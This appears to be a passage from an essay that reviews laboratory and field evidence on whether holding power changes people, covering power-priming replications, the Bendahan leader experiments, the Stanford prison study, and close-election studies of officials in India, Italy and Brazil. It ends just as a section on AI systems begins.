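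As a precaution, Galinsky et al. moved students to a different room before the fan test. When they questioned everyone afterwards, nobody reported suspecting a link between the essay and the fan. This is some evidence against expectancy, but people are not always aware of what influenced them, and some are too polite to say that they saw through an experiment. A researcher could test for expectancy by describing the procedure to people who don't take part and asking them how participants would behave. If these people predicted the published results, expectancy would remain a possible explanation.

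Some designs are less exposed to these problems than others. In the hypocrisy study, each participant judged only their own misdeeds or only other people's, so no one could see that the researchers were comparing the two. Cusack and colleagues rehearsed a script, had a different researcher run the second golf experiment, and then moved online partly to limit the experimenter's influence.

Expectancy cannot explain the failed replications, which showed no effect. It is a reason to doubt the successful experiments, and it may be one reason why the original authors find effects that other researchers do not.

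### When defenders say power priming works

Defenders of priming argue that it works only under certain conditions, some of which came from the original experiments. Anderson and Galinsky found that power increased risk-taking less when people felt responsible. Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky found that power made people hypocritical, but that those who had gained it illegitimately judged themselves more strictly than they judged others.

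Another proposal is that the effect of recalling having power depends on how easily the memory comes. A person who quickly thinks of a time when she had power may conclude that she is a powerful person, while someone who struggles to think of one may conclude the opposite. The same instructions could then raise one person's sense of power and lower another's.

Mayiwar and Lai (2019) repeated an experiment in which Lammers, Stoker and Stapel compared memories of controlling others with memories of being free from control. They found weaker effects on stereotyping and no effect on the tendency to approach rewards, compared with a control group. In a reply, *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers attributed the stereotyping result to an unreliable measure and the approach result to a change in the instructions. They maintained that the data still allowed for medium-sized effects.

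Either explanation could be correct, but a defender can always find some difference between two experiments after the fact. Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that if hidden conditions explain the failures in their collection, such conditions must have affected all 52 independent attempts. They ask original researchers to state in advance when an effect should appear.

The most interesting factor is how powerful a person usually feels, because theories that describe power as an amplifier predict that its effects will differ between people. In *Power and Revenge*, Strelan, Weick and Vasiljevic had 56 Australian students write about having or lacking power. The students then imagined that a friend had promised to post their job application but forgot, so they missed out on an interview. On average, recalling power did not change how much they wanted revenge. But among students who had recalled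 having power, those who usually felt powerless wanted more revenge than those who usually felt powerful.

The same pattern appeared with 42 British students, this time with a neutral comparison group, and in two more studies that used a powerful posture and a hand gesture. If the pattern is real, experimenters who compare only averages will miss it, as in the earlier example of people dividing $10. It would also mean a feeling of power is most dangerous in people who are not used to it.

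The evidence is thin, however. Detecting differences in how people respond takes a larger sample than detecting an average response, and these samples were small. In the two writing studies, the link between usual powerlessness and revenge among people who had recalled power only just reached significance (*p* = 0.046 and 0.047, where the threshold is 0.05). The students were also rating how they would likely feel in an imaginary situation. A proper test would need several hundred people, a preregistered prediction and a real opportunity for revenge.

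### Judgment, empathy and risk-taking

The experiments on judgment suggest that feeling powerful makes people quicker to act, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The fan and die-rolling experiments had small samples, and acting quickly is sometimes the right decision, as it was in the blackjack experiment. The evidence that feeling powerful makes people excuse their own faults comes mainly from a paper with a discredited co-author, and the evidence on stereotyping weakened when another team tested it.

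The claim about empathy has the weakest support, because it failed the best test. *Many Labs 3* tested more than 3,000 people and found no effect on perspective-taking. This suggests that remembering a time when they had power has little or no average effect on whether people consider someone else's point of view. The experiments lasted less than an afternoon and participants only remembered having power, so the results leave open whether a landlord loses touch with her tenants over twenty years.

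The evidence on risk-taking is mixed. The clearest failures came from studies that had people hold powerful poses, so they are only indirect evidence against studies that had people recall having power. Anderson and Galinsky's data also provide some support for their explanation that power increases risk-taking by making people more optimistic. But that explanation needs a large, preregistered test with real money at stake. Until it passes one, the safest estimate is that recalling power makes people at most slightly more willing to take risks.

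## Experiments that give people real control over others

Other researchers have given participants structural power, such as control over other people's pay, and not just the feeling of power. They choose the powerful at random and often put money at stake. But a supervisor who can cut wages has choices that other supervisors lack, so differences in behavior may again reflect opportunity and not a change in the person. Of these experiments, only those where people with more and less power faced the same choices are evidence that power changes the person who holds it.

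### Supervisors who controlled pay

In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated company. Half of the students could give raises, deduct pay and transfer workers. The other half had the same job but could only use persuasion. The students did not know that Kipnis had invented the workers. He had also fixed the workers' output in advance, so a student who thought badly of them could not have been reacting to worse work.

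In *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), students with power tried to influence their workers 198 times and used persuasion in only 32 of those attempts (16%). Students without power used persuasion every time, but they had no other means of influence, so the difference is an effect of opportunity.

Kipnis's questionnaire at the end is more informative because everyone answered the same questions. Students with power rated the workers lower. They tended to attribute the workers' efforts to outside causes such as pay, while students without power were almost three times as likely to credit the workers' own motivation. Kipnis also asked whether they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke. Of the students without power, 79% (11 of 14) said yes, compared with 35% (5 of 14) of those with power. This difference would not have been significant under the standard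 test if one more student with power had said yes.

These results look as if power changed the students' judgment, but ordinary reasoning could explain part of them. A student who offers a raise and then sees good output has reason to think the money worked. A student who has only sent encouragement has no such explanation and may conclude that the worker is keen. Someone without power who read both sets of messages might have drawn the same conclusions. The result could still be harmful in a real company, because a manager who thinks her bonuses explain all her staff's effort will undervalue them.

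Kipnis also found that the more often powerful students tried to influence the workers, the lower their opinion of the workers was. He could not tell whether these attempts lowered the students' opinion or a low opinion led them to make more attempts. The finding does not show that power corrupted the students, since none of them had a chance to enrich themselves at a worker's expense.

MacLellan searched for a replication of Kipnis's study and found none, and none of the nine researchers in the field he asked knew of one. He then ran his own pilot with only seven students, three of whom openly questioned whether the workers existed. Because the students with power almost never used it, he concluded that management norms had changed. But he counted only threats as using power, and all four students with power offered their workers a raise. The pilot therefore does not contradict Kipnis's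 findings, but it is also far too small to support them.

### Leaders who could take from followers

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, came closer to testing Acton's claim by giving leaders real power over other people's money. In their first study, they randomly chose 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland to be leaders. Each leader made a single anonymous decision about how much money to give themselves and their followers, who were in the same room. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Half of the leaders also had an extra option that was very profitable for them and very bad for their followers.

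| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial (half of leaders only) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

A hundred points were worth $5.60. The instructions labeled the first option the default and numbered the others, without calling any of them antisocial. Both antisocial options cost followers more in total than the leader gained.

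Bendahan and colleagues concluded that power corrupts. They estimated that 39% of leaders with one follower and three options would choose an antisocial option, compared with 61% of those with three followers and three options, 59% of those with one follower and four options, and 78% of those with three followers and four options.

However, the choices also changed. When a leader took 50 extra points, a single follower lost 60, while three followers lost 20 each. A leader who is willing to take the extra points as long as nobody loses more than 30 will refuse with one follower and accept with three, without having changed. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that leaders who raid public funds also take only a little from each citizen. That is true, but it makes their result a good model of how opportunity works rather than proof that leaders change.

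Leaders gave up 10 points by choosing the prosocial option whether they had one follower or three, but that choice raised the group's total by 50 points with three followers and by only 10 with one. Leaders who wanted the group to do well therefore had a stronger reason to be generous when they had three followers, yet leaders with three followers were more likely to choose an antisocial option.

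It is also unclear what the fourth option did. Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's satisfaction beyond the social norm as

*U* = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*x* − *n*),

where *L* is the money the leader starts with, *x* is how far she goes in favoring herself, *l* is what she gains from each step, *n* is the furthest point that the norm allows, and *c* is the psychological cost of each step beyond it. They propose that *c* falls as power rises, which would be a change effect. In this model, if *c* is greater than *l*, the leader stops at the norm however much she could take. Offering her a worse option would make no difference, so the rise from 39% to 59% would have to mean that *c* fell.

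But the model assumes that guilt grows in proportion to the amount taken. Someone may instead feel equally guilty about breaking the norm by any amount, and give up as many as 100 points to avoid it. She would turn down a gain of 50 points but accept a gain of 150. If many leaders were like her, the fourth option would produce more antisocial choices even if power changed no one. The experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities.

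### Measuring leaders before and after they gained power

In the second study, 168 leaders each made 15 decisions, in three stages of five. Each leader began with one follower and three options. In the second stage, Bendahan and colleagues gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two more followers each, and in the third they gave the same leaders an additional, very antisocial option. The other 96 leaders kept one follower and three options throughout.

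Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% chose the antisocial option, and the researchers announced the results to everyone. Yet among leaders who had not endorsed that option, 53% of those whose power stayed the same and 81% of those who gained power chose it at least once in the last two stages. A small amount of power was therefore enough for about half of the leaders to break a rule they had just supported, and more power raised that share by 28 percentage points.

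For leaders who gained power, the estimated probability of choosing an antisocial option in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% in the second and 39% in the third. For the others, it stayed between 13% and 15%. Most of the rise came in the third stage, when a new option tripled what a leader could gain from each antisocial choice. The rise in the second stage, when only the number of followers changed, was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). The comparison of leaders before and after they gained power therefore does not hold their options constant.

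The researchers had also given everyone a personality test seven weeks earlier. People who scored higher on honesty made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but honesty did not significantly affect how much power worsened a leader's behavior. Bendahan and colleagues say that honesty did not "shield" leaders. That may be too strong, because a study with 72 leaders in the high-power group could easily miss such an effect. Honest leaders also still behaved somewhat better in the third and final stage, when the correlation between honesty and antisocial choices was −0.22, compared with −0.30 in the first.

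Leaders' choices in the first stage were a much better guide. Across all 168 leaders, the number of antisocial choices in the first stage had a correlation of 0.79 with the number in the third, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Leaders who behaved worse than others when they had little power therefore tended to behave worse than others later, even though those who gained power behaved worse on average. Few voters have evidence this good, because the leaders' early choices were anonymous and involved the same temptation as their later ones.

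Power also had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone, which the researchers measured in saliva three weeks before the game. It increased the growth of antisocial choices in leaders at both high and low levels, but the effect was more than twice as large for those well above the average level as for those well below it. The researchers controlled for sex, because men had on average more than five times as much testosterone as women. A model that treated men and women as separate groups gave nearly the same result. Testosterone may still stand in for some other trait, because the researchers didn't assign it at random. The finding also comes from a single sample and needs replication.

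Bendahan and colleagues suggest a better experiment. Each leader would have the same choice about one follower throughout, while the researchers added other followers and options outside that relationship. If leaders who gained power began to treat that follower worse, the extra options could not directly explain it. This design is close to offering the lottery's winners and losers the same bribe in the hypothetical town.

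### Who becomes more selfish and who less

Two well-known studies suggest that power makes some people more selfish and others less selfish. Neither gave people much real power, but both offered everyone the same choices, unlike the study by Bendahan and colleagues.

Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) used subtle cues to make students feel powerful. They compared communally oriented students, who tend to care for others according to their needs, with exchange-oriented students, who expect a fair return for what they give. In MacLellan's account, students divided work between themselves and an absent participant. The exchange-oriented students gave more of it to the other person, and the communally oriented students took more of it themselves. Because the study relied on cues, it is open to the doubts about power priming, and it does not show that power over an employee's job would have the same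 effect.

In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, DeCelles and colleagues (2012) studied moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. In their experiment, students wrote about either having power or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool, and each point improved their chances in a lottery for $100. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. After writing about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. If the weak and strong groups were the same size, the average after writing about power was also about 6.5, as in the earlier example of people dividing $10.

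This is the amplifying pattern that Guinote's theory predicts. Bendahan and colleagues expected something similar, with honest leaders resisting the effects of power, but did not find it. Their leaders had real power and real money to gain, so their result deserves more weight for officials who have chances to enrich themselves. However, the two studies measured different traits and different kinds of power. The evidence does not settle whether good character protects people from the effects of power.

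Researchers also disagree about why power would affect people differently. *The effects of power on prosocial outcomes* (DeMarree, Briñol and Petty, 2014) compares three explanations. Chen and colleagues think people learn over a lifetime to associate power with either responsibility or self-interest, so that having power brings that goal to mind. Howard, Gardner and Thompson (2007) think people use power to do what they were already inclined to do, an opportunity effect. DeMarree and colleagues propose that power makes people more confident in whatever they are already thinking, so a kind thought becomes more likely to lead to a kind act.

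To test their explanation, DeMarree and colleagues prompted 94 students with words about cooperation or competition, then had them recall having or lacking power. The words affected how cooperative students said they were, but only among those who recalled having power. The students had no actual power to use, so the opportunities power gives people cannot explain the result. But the study shares the weaknesses of other recall studies, and it measured how students described themselves, which may not match how they would treat an employee.

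Wanting power might matter too. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that power corrupts by making people more narcissistic, particularly by making them feel entitled to exploit others, and that this would happen most to people with high testosterone. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports that they found structural power did increase this kind of narcissism in those who wanted power most. Everyone can answer the same questionnaire about entitlement, so differences in opportunity are less of a problem here. But someone who has just become the boss may report feeling entitled to more deference because the role does entitle her to it.

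If power does the most harm to those who want it most, experiments that choose leaders at random will underestimate its effect on real officials. Suppose office corrupts a fifth of ambitious people and nobody else. If a quarter of the leaders chosen by lottery are ambitious, office will corrupt 5% of those leaders. If every elected leader is ambitious, it will corrupt 20% of them.

### The Stanford and BBC prisons

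The most famous experiment on power is also among the least reliable. In 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly assigned healthy male students to be guards or prisoners. He planned to run it for two weeks but stopped after six days. By then, guards had forced prisoners to do push-ups, denied them the toilet and made them sleep on concrete. According to Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Zimbardo's explanation was that everyday people can become sadistic tyrants when they have too much power.

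That claim holds only if the guards thought of the cruelty themselves. The French researcher Thibault Le Texier studied the experiment's archives and interviewed 15 participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the experimenters had given the guards precise instructions for treating the prisoners and had not told the guards that they were subjects too. The experiment also drew heavily on a mock prison that students in one of Zimbardo's classes had run three months earlier. In one recording, the student acting as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher and says the study could help reform prisons.

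This is an expectancy effect in which the experimenters openly stated what they hoped to see. The guards may have thought they were helping with research for a good cause, so their conduct is evidence about obedience at least as much as about power. Zimbardo replied that telling guards to be firm was not telling them to be cruel, and that they invented some of the abuses themselves. He is right that the coaching does not account for everything, but the experiment cannot show how the guards would have behaved without it.

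Even without the coaching, the experiment could not have shown that power changed the guards. The prisoners had no authority over anyone, so their behavior doesn't show what the guards would have done with the same options and no power. Some guards were cruel, others were strict but fair, and a few did the prisoners favors.

The volunteers may also have been unusual. Scientific American notes that a small group of young men cannot represent the full range of personalities. Carnahan and McFarland (2007) advertised for volunteers using two versions of a notice, and the people who answered the one that mentioned "prison life" scored higher on aggression and social dominance and lower on empathy. Because the Stanford volunteers were randomly assigned to their roles, any initial difference in cruelty between guards and prisoners was due to chance, but both groups may have been crueler than most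 people.

In 2001, the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran another mock prison, which the BBC filmed and broadcast. They randomly divided 15 men into five guards and ten prisoners. The guards had better food and living quarters and could reward or punish prisoners. Reicher and Haslam set the rules, but they did not act as prison officials or tell the guards how to behave.

The guards never agreed on how to use their authority, and some were uneasy about having it. The prisoners became more united after the researchers ruled out further promotions to guard, and on the sixth day they overthrew the guards. The men then set up a commune, but it soon ran into trouble. Some of them began planning a harsher regime with themselves in charge, and the researchers ended the study on the eighth day. Reicher and Haslam concluded that people use a role's power harshly only when they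 identify with the role and the group behind it, and that a group that fails to govern itself may come to accept tyranny.

The guards in the BBC study had more power than the prisoners and mostly did not abuse it, so power does not make cruelty inevitable. But they knew that a national audience would see them, and they may have behaved better than they would have in private. Zimbardo dismissed the study as reality television. Each study also observed only one prison, and the guards in it influenced each other, so the behavior of five cautious guards is closer to one observation than to five independent ones.

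### From a few minutes to years in office

The first experiment by Bendahan and colleagues took about 15 minutes, and the mock prisons lasted about a week. Real officials hold power for years, around people who may want favors from them or want their jobs.

Some features of these experiments probably make power look worse than it is. Leaders in the money games were anonymous, could not get caught, and would never knowingly meet their followers. Bendahan and colleagues point out that most real leaders think about the risk of getting caught before they act. Participants may also assume that an option is acceptable because the experimenter offered it, so an accountant who would take $3 from a stranger in a game may never consider taking $3,000 from a client.

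Other features of these experiments probably make power look safer than it is. In the second experiment, leaders earned $59 on average, which is good pay for a student but far less than a government contract is worth. They also had no subordinates to flatter them and no time to get used to privileges.

A small effect can also build up over time. Suppose that each year in office corrupts 2% of the officials who are still honest. An experiment with 100 leaders that reproduced a full year's effect would corrupt about two of them, too few to distinguish from chance. But after 20 years, about a third of the officials who started out honest would be corrupt. To detect a change that slow, researchers have to follow people who hold real posts, and few of them were chosen at random.

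## Evidence from people who hold office

Following real officials for years would reveal slow changes, but it brings back the problem of selection, because parties and voters choose most officials. Economists and political scientists have partly solved this problem by studying nearly tied elections.

### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Suppose one candidate for a council seat gets 1,004 votes and another gets 998. A rainstorm on polling day could have reversed the result, so the winner is unlikely to be much more ambitious or dishonest than the loser. Over hundreds of such contests, these differences average out, much as they would in the hypothetical town's lottery, and the main remaining difference is that the winners took office. If narrow winners later behave differently from narrow losers, winning is the likely cause.

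Few contests are that close, so researchers include somewhat wider margins and correct for them. A common version, called a regression discontinuity design, uses the equation

*Y* = *a* + *τD* + *bM* + *cDM* + *e*,

where *Y* is an outcome such as the growth of a politician's wealth, *M* is the margin of victory (negative for losers), and *D* is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. The terms with *b* and *c* allow popular candidates to differ from unpopular ones, and *e* covers everything else. The number that matters is *τ*, the jump in the outcome where a losing margin becomes a winning one.

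The method fails if some candidates can control whether they narrowly win or lose, for example by stuffing ballot boxes. Caughey and Sekhon (2011) found that narrow winners and losers of elections to the US House of Representatives differed before the election. Eggers and colleagues (2015) then checked more than 40,000 close races in several countries and found no other set of elections with the same problem. The problem seems rare, though the risk is probably greatest where politicians are most corrupt.

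Even a perfectly tied election, like the lottery, removes only the selection effect, so researchers still have to give winners and losers the same choices to find out whether holding office changed the winners.

### The same game for winners and losers

Enemark, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, studied Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an earlier election. The politicians played games that measured reciprocity, the habit of returning favors, and those who held office reciprocated more. Both groups played the same games, so the powers of office cannot directly explain the difference. Of the studies of real officials discussed here, this one comes closest to isolating a change effect.

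It is hard to say whether this change is for the worse. Enemark and colleagues note that reciprocity underlies vote trading between legislators and help for constituents, but also bribery. A councillor has to return some favors to get much done for her ward, but she would be easy to bribe if she always returned them.

An experiment in Mozambique suggests that reciprocity can also support corruption. In *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues set up a game in which citizens could send bribes to actual local leaders. Citizens sent bribes to the leaders whom the researchers had seen taking community money, and those leaders were likely to return the favor. How people played an ordinary trust game partly explained this behavior. If everyone had been purely selfish, leaders would have kept the money and done nothing in return, so citizens would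 have sent none. If office made the Zambian politicians more reciprocal, it may have made them better partners in corrupt deals as well as honest ones.

The Zambian result also has explanations that don't involve power changing the winners. Losing an election may change people too. A candidate who spent his savings on a campaign and then felt let down by his neighbors may become less inclined to return favors, and researchers comparing winners with losers would mistake this for an effect of office. They could check by having candidates play the games before and after the election. Winners may also have become richer by the time they played, making it a smaller sacrifice to give money back.

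### Politicians who get richer

Indian candidates must disclose their assets each time they run for office. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) used these disclosures to compare winners of state elections with runners-up. Winners' assets grew 3–5 percentage points a year faster, and the difference also appeared in close elections. If a winner and a runner-up started with the same amount, and the winner's wealth grew 14% a year and the runner-up's 10%, the winner would have about 20% more after five years. Rikhil Bhavnani found a similar result in a separate study, with winners' assets growing 4–6% more than those of runners-up, according to the Association for Democratic Reforms, an Indian group that collects the disclosures.

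The gains were larger in more corrupt states and for ministers. In an earlier version of the paper, Fisman and colleagues estimated that ministers' assets grew 13–29 percentage points a year faster than losing candidates' did. Ministers control permits and contracts that ordinary members of a state assembly do not, so this pattern looks like an effect of opportunity. A change in character would explain it only if becoming a minister changed people far more than winning a seat does.

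In the earlier version, the benefit of winning was also concentrated among incumbents, because the assets of incumbents who lost grew slowly. Part of the gap between winners and losers may therefore reflect what politicians lose when they leave office. The figures are also limited because candidates report their own wealth and may put property in a relative's name, and because the comparison covers only people who ran again.

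In *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments*, Chaudhary and Yuan (2021) tracked the assets of senior Indian civil servants, who earn fixed salaries, before and after transfers. They used the trend among other officials to estimate what would have happened without a move. After a transfer to an important ministry, the annual growth rate of an official's assets was 10% higher by value and 4.4% higher by number. Everyone in the study was already an official, so it compares more power with less. But the officials keenest to make money may also be the ones who lobby for the powerful ministries.

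Holding office does not make politicians richer everywhere. In *On the Returns to Holding Political Office*, Berg (2020) compared Swedish local candidates who barely won a seat between 1991 and 2006 with candidates from the same party who barely missed one. She found no financial gain from winning in either the short or the long run. Some local politicians elsewhere do profit from office. In a study of Brazilian mayors, Bastos describes one whom a court convicted of illicit enrichment for putting up a public building on land he owned and leased to the town.

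These differences between places suggest that the temptations and controls around an office matter a great deal. They are weaker evidence about whether office changes people, because a Swedish councillor could become more selfish without getting richer if there were nothing to steal.

### Time in office

If power changes people slowly, those who have held it longer should behave differently from newcomers. Coviello and Gagliarducci tested this in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (2017), using public contracts in Italian towns. They compared towns where the mayor barely won another term with towns where the mayor barely lost, and found that longer-serving mayors got worse results. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that fewer firms bid, the work cost more, the winner was more likely to be local, and the same firm was more likely to win again.

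Re-elected mayors differ from new ones in more than time in office. Italy introduced a two-term limit in March 1993, so re-elected mayors often could not run again and had less reason to please voters. Coviello and Gagliarducci therefore also used the timing of the reform. Towns held elections at different times, and terms served before the reform did not count toward the limit, so mayors who took office just before it could win two more terms, while those who took office just after it could win only one. The comparison between these two groups also linked longer tenure to worse contracts.

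Coviello and Gagliarducci think the results may reflect collusion that develops between officials and local bidders. That could happen without any change in the mayor's character. A builder is unlikely to propose a secret arrangement to a mayor he has just met, but he may after dealing with him for eight years. The results could also reflect a change in the mayors themselves, if they come to feel obliged to people they know, as the Zambian result suggests. Contract data cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the Italian study is good evidence that long tenure harms procurement but weak evidence about why.

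*Time in Office and the Changing Gender Gap in Dishonesty* (2022) describes a study in West Bengal that gave local politicians the same opportunity to cheat. Each threw a die 30 times in private and earned money for each six they reported. An honest group would average about five sixes. Among inexperienced politicians, women reported significantly fewer sixes than men, but among experienced politicians the gap disappeared.

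*Time in Office and the Changing Gender Gap in Dishonesty* reports on experiments with 356 Indian politicians. The experienced women expressed a stronger distaste for corruption but behaved more dishonestly, which the researchers link to lower risk aversion. The laboratory study of hypocrisy also found strict words alongside lax conduct, but its co-author Stapel fabricated data in other studies. The Indian result is more trustworthy evidence of this pattern, though only among women. It does not show that holding office caused the pattern, because the researchers compared different politicians at one point in time. Cautious, honest women may have been less likely to stay in politics.

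Janezic and Gallego (2020), in *Eliciting preferences for truth-telling in a survey of politicians*, surveyed 816 Spanish mayors and offered a detailed report on the results to those who won a coin flip. Each mayor flipped the coin in private and then said which side had come up. Far more than half said they had won, so many must have lied. Those who said they had won were also more likely to be re-elected. If liars last longer in office, experienced politicians will be less honest than new ones even if holding office changes nobody.

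After Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, its lower house used a lottery to give some members two-year terms and others four-year terms. Dal Bó and Rossi (2011) found that members with longer terms worked harder, which they attribute to having more time to benefit from their effort. Because all of the members held power, the lottery cannot show how holding power affects people, but it does show that holding office securely for longer need not make them worse at their jobs.

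### Mayors who cannot run again

Brazil's audits of town governments offer a way to study what happens when a powerful person no longer has to please voters. From 2003 to 2015, the federal government sent auditors to check how towns of under 500,000 people had spent federal money. It chose the towns by lottery, so the audits were not aimed at mayors already under suspicion.

Brazilian mayors can serve at most two terms in a row. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that mayors who could still run for re-election misappropriated 27% less than those who could not. In the first version of the study, they estimated that second-term mayors diverted about 188,000 reais more than first-term mayors, or about 4% of the federal money their towns received. The difference was larger where citizens had less access to information.

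First-term and second-term mayors held the same post, so power itself does not explain the difference. Ferraz and Finan interpret it as evidence that voters restrain first-term mayors. But second-term mayors have also spent four more years in office, and someone who believes that power corrupts could argue that those years corrupted them.

Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, provide evidence that helps to choose between these explanations. They used GPT-4, a language model, to read all 2,197 audit reports, about 185,000 pages, and record how much corruption each one described. Its estimates of the share of money involved correlated at 0.44 to 0.47 with earlier human estimates, which correlated at only 0.48 to 0.71 with each other. Corruption is therefore hard to measure even from a detailed audit, so small differences should be interpreted cautiously.

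Over the whole period, first-term mayors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to have any corruption in their reports; the overall rate was 77%. The differences in the number of cases and in the share of money were not statistically significant. Dahis and colleagues compared towns where the previous mayor had barely won or barely lost. They found no statistically significant differences, but the estimates were too imprecise to contradict the main results.

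The gap in corruption between first-term and second-term mayors was clear in the audits of 2003 and 2004, close to zero for the two mayoral terms from 2005 to 2012, and large again from 2013 to 2015. If four more years in office strongly changed mayors' characters, second-term mayors should have been more corrupt in all of these periods.

Dahis and colleagues suggest that the threat of prosecution explains part of this pattern. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those elected in 2000, and the risk fell sharply for those elected in 2012. Courts could punish mayors in either term, so when prosecution was more likely, the voters' threat to remove first-term mayors mattered less. This is what we would expect if mayors' dispositions stayed much the same and the consequences changed. But the explanation rests on a few electoral terms, and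 the researchers found some signs that a fast-growing party's less carefully screened candidates also contributed.

Dahis and colleagues report an estimate by Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) that an audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely. *Do government audits reduce corruption?*, the 2018 paper, also reports smaller effects on other mayors in the same party, who seem to have learned from what happened to their colleagues. Bobonis and colleagues (2016) found less corruption in Puerto Rican towns audited shortly before an election, but no lasting improvement in later audits. Audits therefore seem to work mostly by making mayors expect consequences, and the benefit may not outlast that expectation.

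### Who wants office

Close elections can show how winning affects a candidate, but not whether candidates differ from people who never run. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) examined a related question with more than 600 final-year students in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Students who reported implausibly high totals were more likely to want a government job. They did not hold office yet, so office cannot have made them dishonest.

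Hanna and Wang also gave the die task to government nurses. Those who appeared to cheat more were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work, which suggests that the task measures something relevant to real jobs. Hiring the most able applicants would not have selected more honest ones, because ability was not correlated with honesty. Students' stated attitudes to corruption did not reliably predict who wanted a government job.

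The pattern was the opposite in Denmark, where Barfort and colleagues (2019) gave students a similar task and found that the more honest ones preferred public service, while the dishonest ones leaned towards better-paid private jobs. The selection effect can therefore work in either direction. It probably depends on what people expect a government job to offer, such as bribes where officials often take them, or modest pay and useful work where they rarely do.

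In *"Good Politicians"*, Gulzar and Khan (2023) varied how they described political office to ordinary people in Pakistan. When they emphasized helping others instead of gaining respect and status, people were more likely to run and to win, and the policies that followed were closer to what citizens wanted. The way someone presents an office can evidently change who seeks it.

Elections also filter the people who run. In an experiment with 472 groups of citizens in rural Burkina Faso, the political scientist Malte Lierl found that voters tended to choose benevolent people to make decisions about money. They were also more willing to punish elected decision makers who stole, although an unexpected harmful effect of elections offset these benefits. Village voters may know their candidates well, but voters had no way to find out which of the Spanish mayors lied about the coin toss.

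### Hubris syndrome

The best-known claim that high office changes its holder's personality comes from a 2009 paper in the medical journal *Brain* by David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson. After reviewing a century of US presidents and British prime ministers, they proposed a condition called hubris syndrome. They listed 14 symptoms, including contempt for others' advice, a belief that one answers only to history or God, and a habit of speaking of oneself as "we". A diagnosis requires at least three symptoms, including at least one of the five that do not belong to any recognized personality disorder. They diagnosed the syndrome in leaders including Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

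Owen and Davidson regard hubris syndrome as an acquired condition that power triggers and that usually fades after the person leaves office. If they are right, holding power can change a person greatly, though usually not permanently. They exclude leaders whose mental illness could explain the symptoms. They also think modesty and openness to criticism offer some protection.

Case histories are a reasonable way to propose a new condition, but diagnosing leaders from biographies and news reports cannot establish that power caused it. Owen and Davidson knew how each leader's decisions had turned out, and a leader who starts a disastrous war looks more hubristic than one whose similar gamble succeeds. Owen had also been a political rival of Thatcher's. Nobody can observe how these leaders would have behaved if they had narrowly lost, and few biographers record how people of similar temperament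 behave in ordinary jobs.

The recovery after leaving office is also ambiguous. Some symptoms, such as ignoring the cabinet, would vanish even if a former prime minister's personality stayed the same, because she no longer has a cabinet. Other symptoms may help leaders win power. Extreme confidence is useful in a campaign, so a leader who seems to develop it in office may have had it all along.

In *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (2014), Garrard, Owen and colleagues looked for more objective signs in the recorded words of Thatcher, Blair and John Major. Major served as a comparison because he had not received the diagnosis. Blair said "I" and "sure" more often as his time in office went on, which fits the idea that power changed him. But Thatcher and Blair used "we" more often relative to "I" than Major did throughout their time in office, and a difference present from the start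 fits selection better. Three leaders are too few to settle the question, but the same method could settle it if researchers collected speeches from many leaders, including early ones from before they held power, and had people or software rate them without knowing who spoke or when.

### How field and laboratory results compare

Laboratory experiments agree most closely with studies of real officials when power brings new ways to gain. Leaders in the experiments by Bendahan and colleagues took more from their followers when they could, and Indian ministers gained more than other election winners. But the laboratory leaders were anonymous, and the Swedish results suggest that these leaders' behavior poorly predicts how officials act where there is little to steal or they are likely to get caught.

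When everyone has the same options, the evidence is thinner and the two kinds of study point in different directions. The Zambian officials returned more favors than the losers did, although theories based on social distance predict that officials become less responsive to other people. In West Bengal, more experienced women cheated more, but the study could not show whether experience changed them or whether the women who gained experience were already different. Neither result amounts to a general decline in conduct, although both are compatible with people in power becoming more comfortable with deals and risks.

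The effect sizes are hard to compare because the share of leaders who choose an antisocial option can't be converted into annual asset growth. But the Brazilian data place a rough limit on the effect of time in office. If four more years had turned half of the honest mayors corrupt, audits from 2005 to 2012 would almost certainly have found a large gap between first and second terms, unless something else had hidden it.

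The same audits could easily miss a slower change. If office corrupted 2% of the remaining honest mayors each year, as in the earlier example, about 8% of them would become corrupt over four extra years. Since about 23% of reports describe no corruption, this would raise the share of reports that describe corruption by only about 2 percentage points, less than half the difference that Dahis and colleagues found over the whole period. The effect would be much larger over 20 years in office, but Brazil limits consecutive terms, so few audits could cover a mayor who had stayed that long.

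## Arguments over whether an AI system would change in the same way

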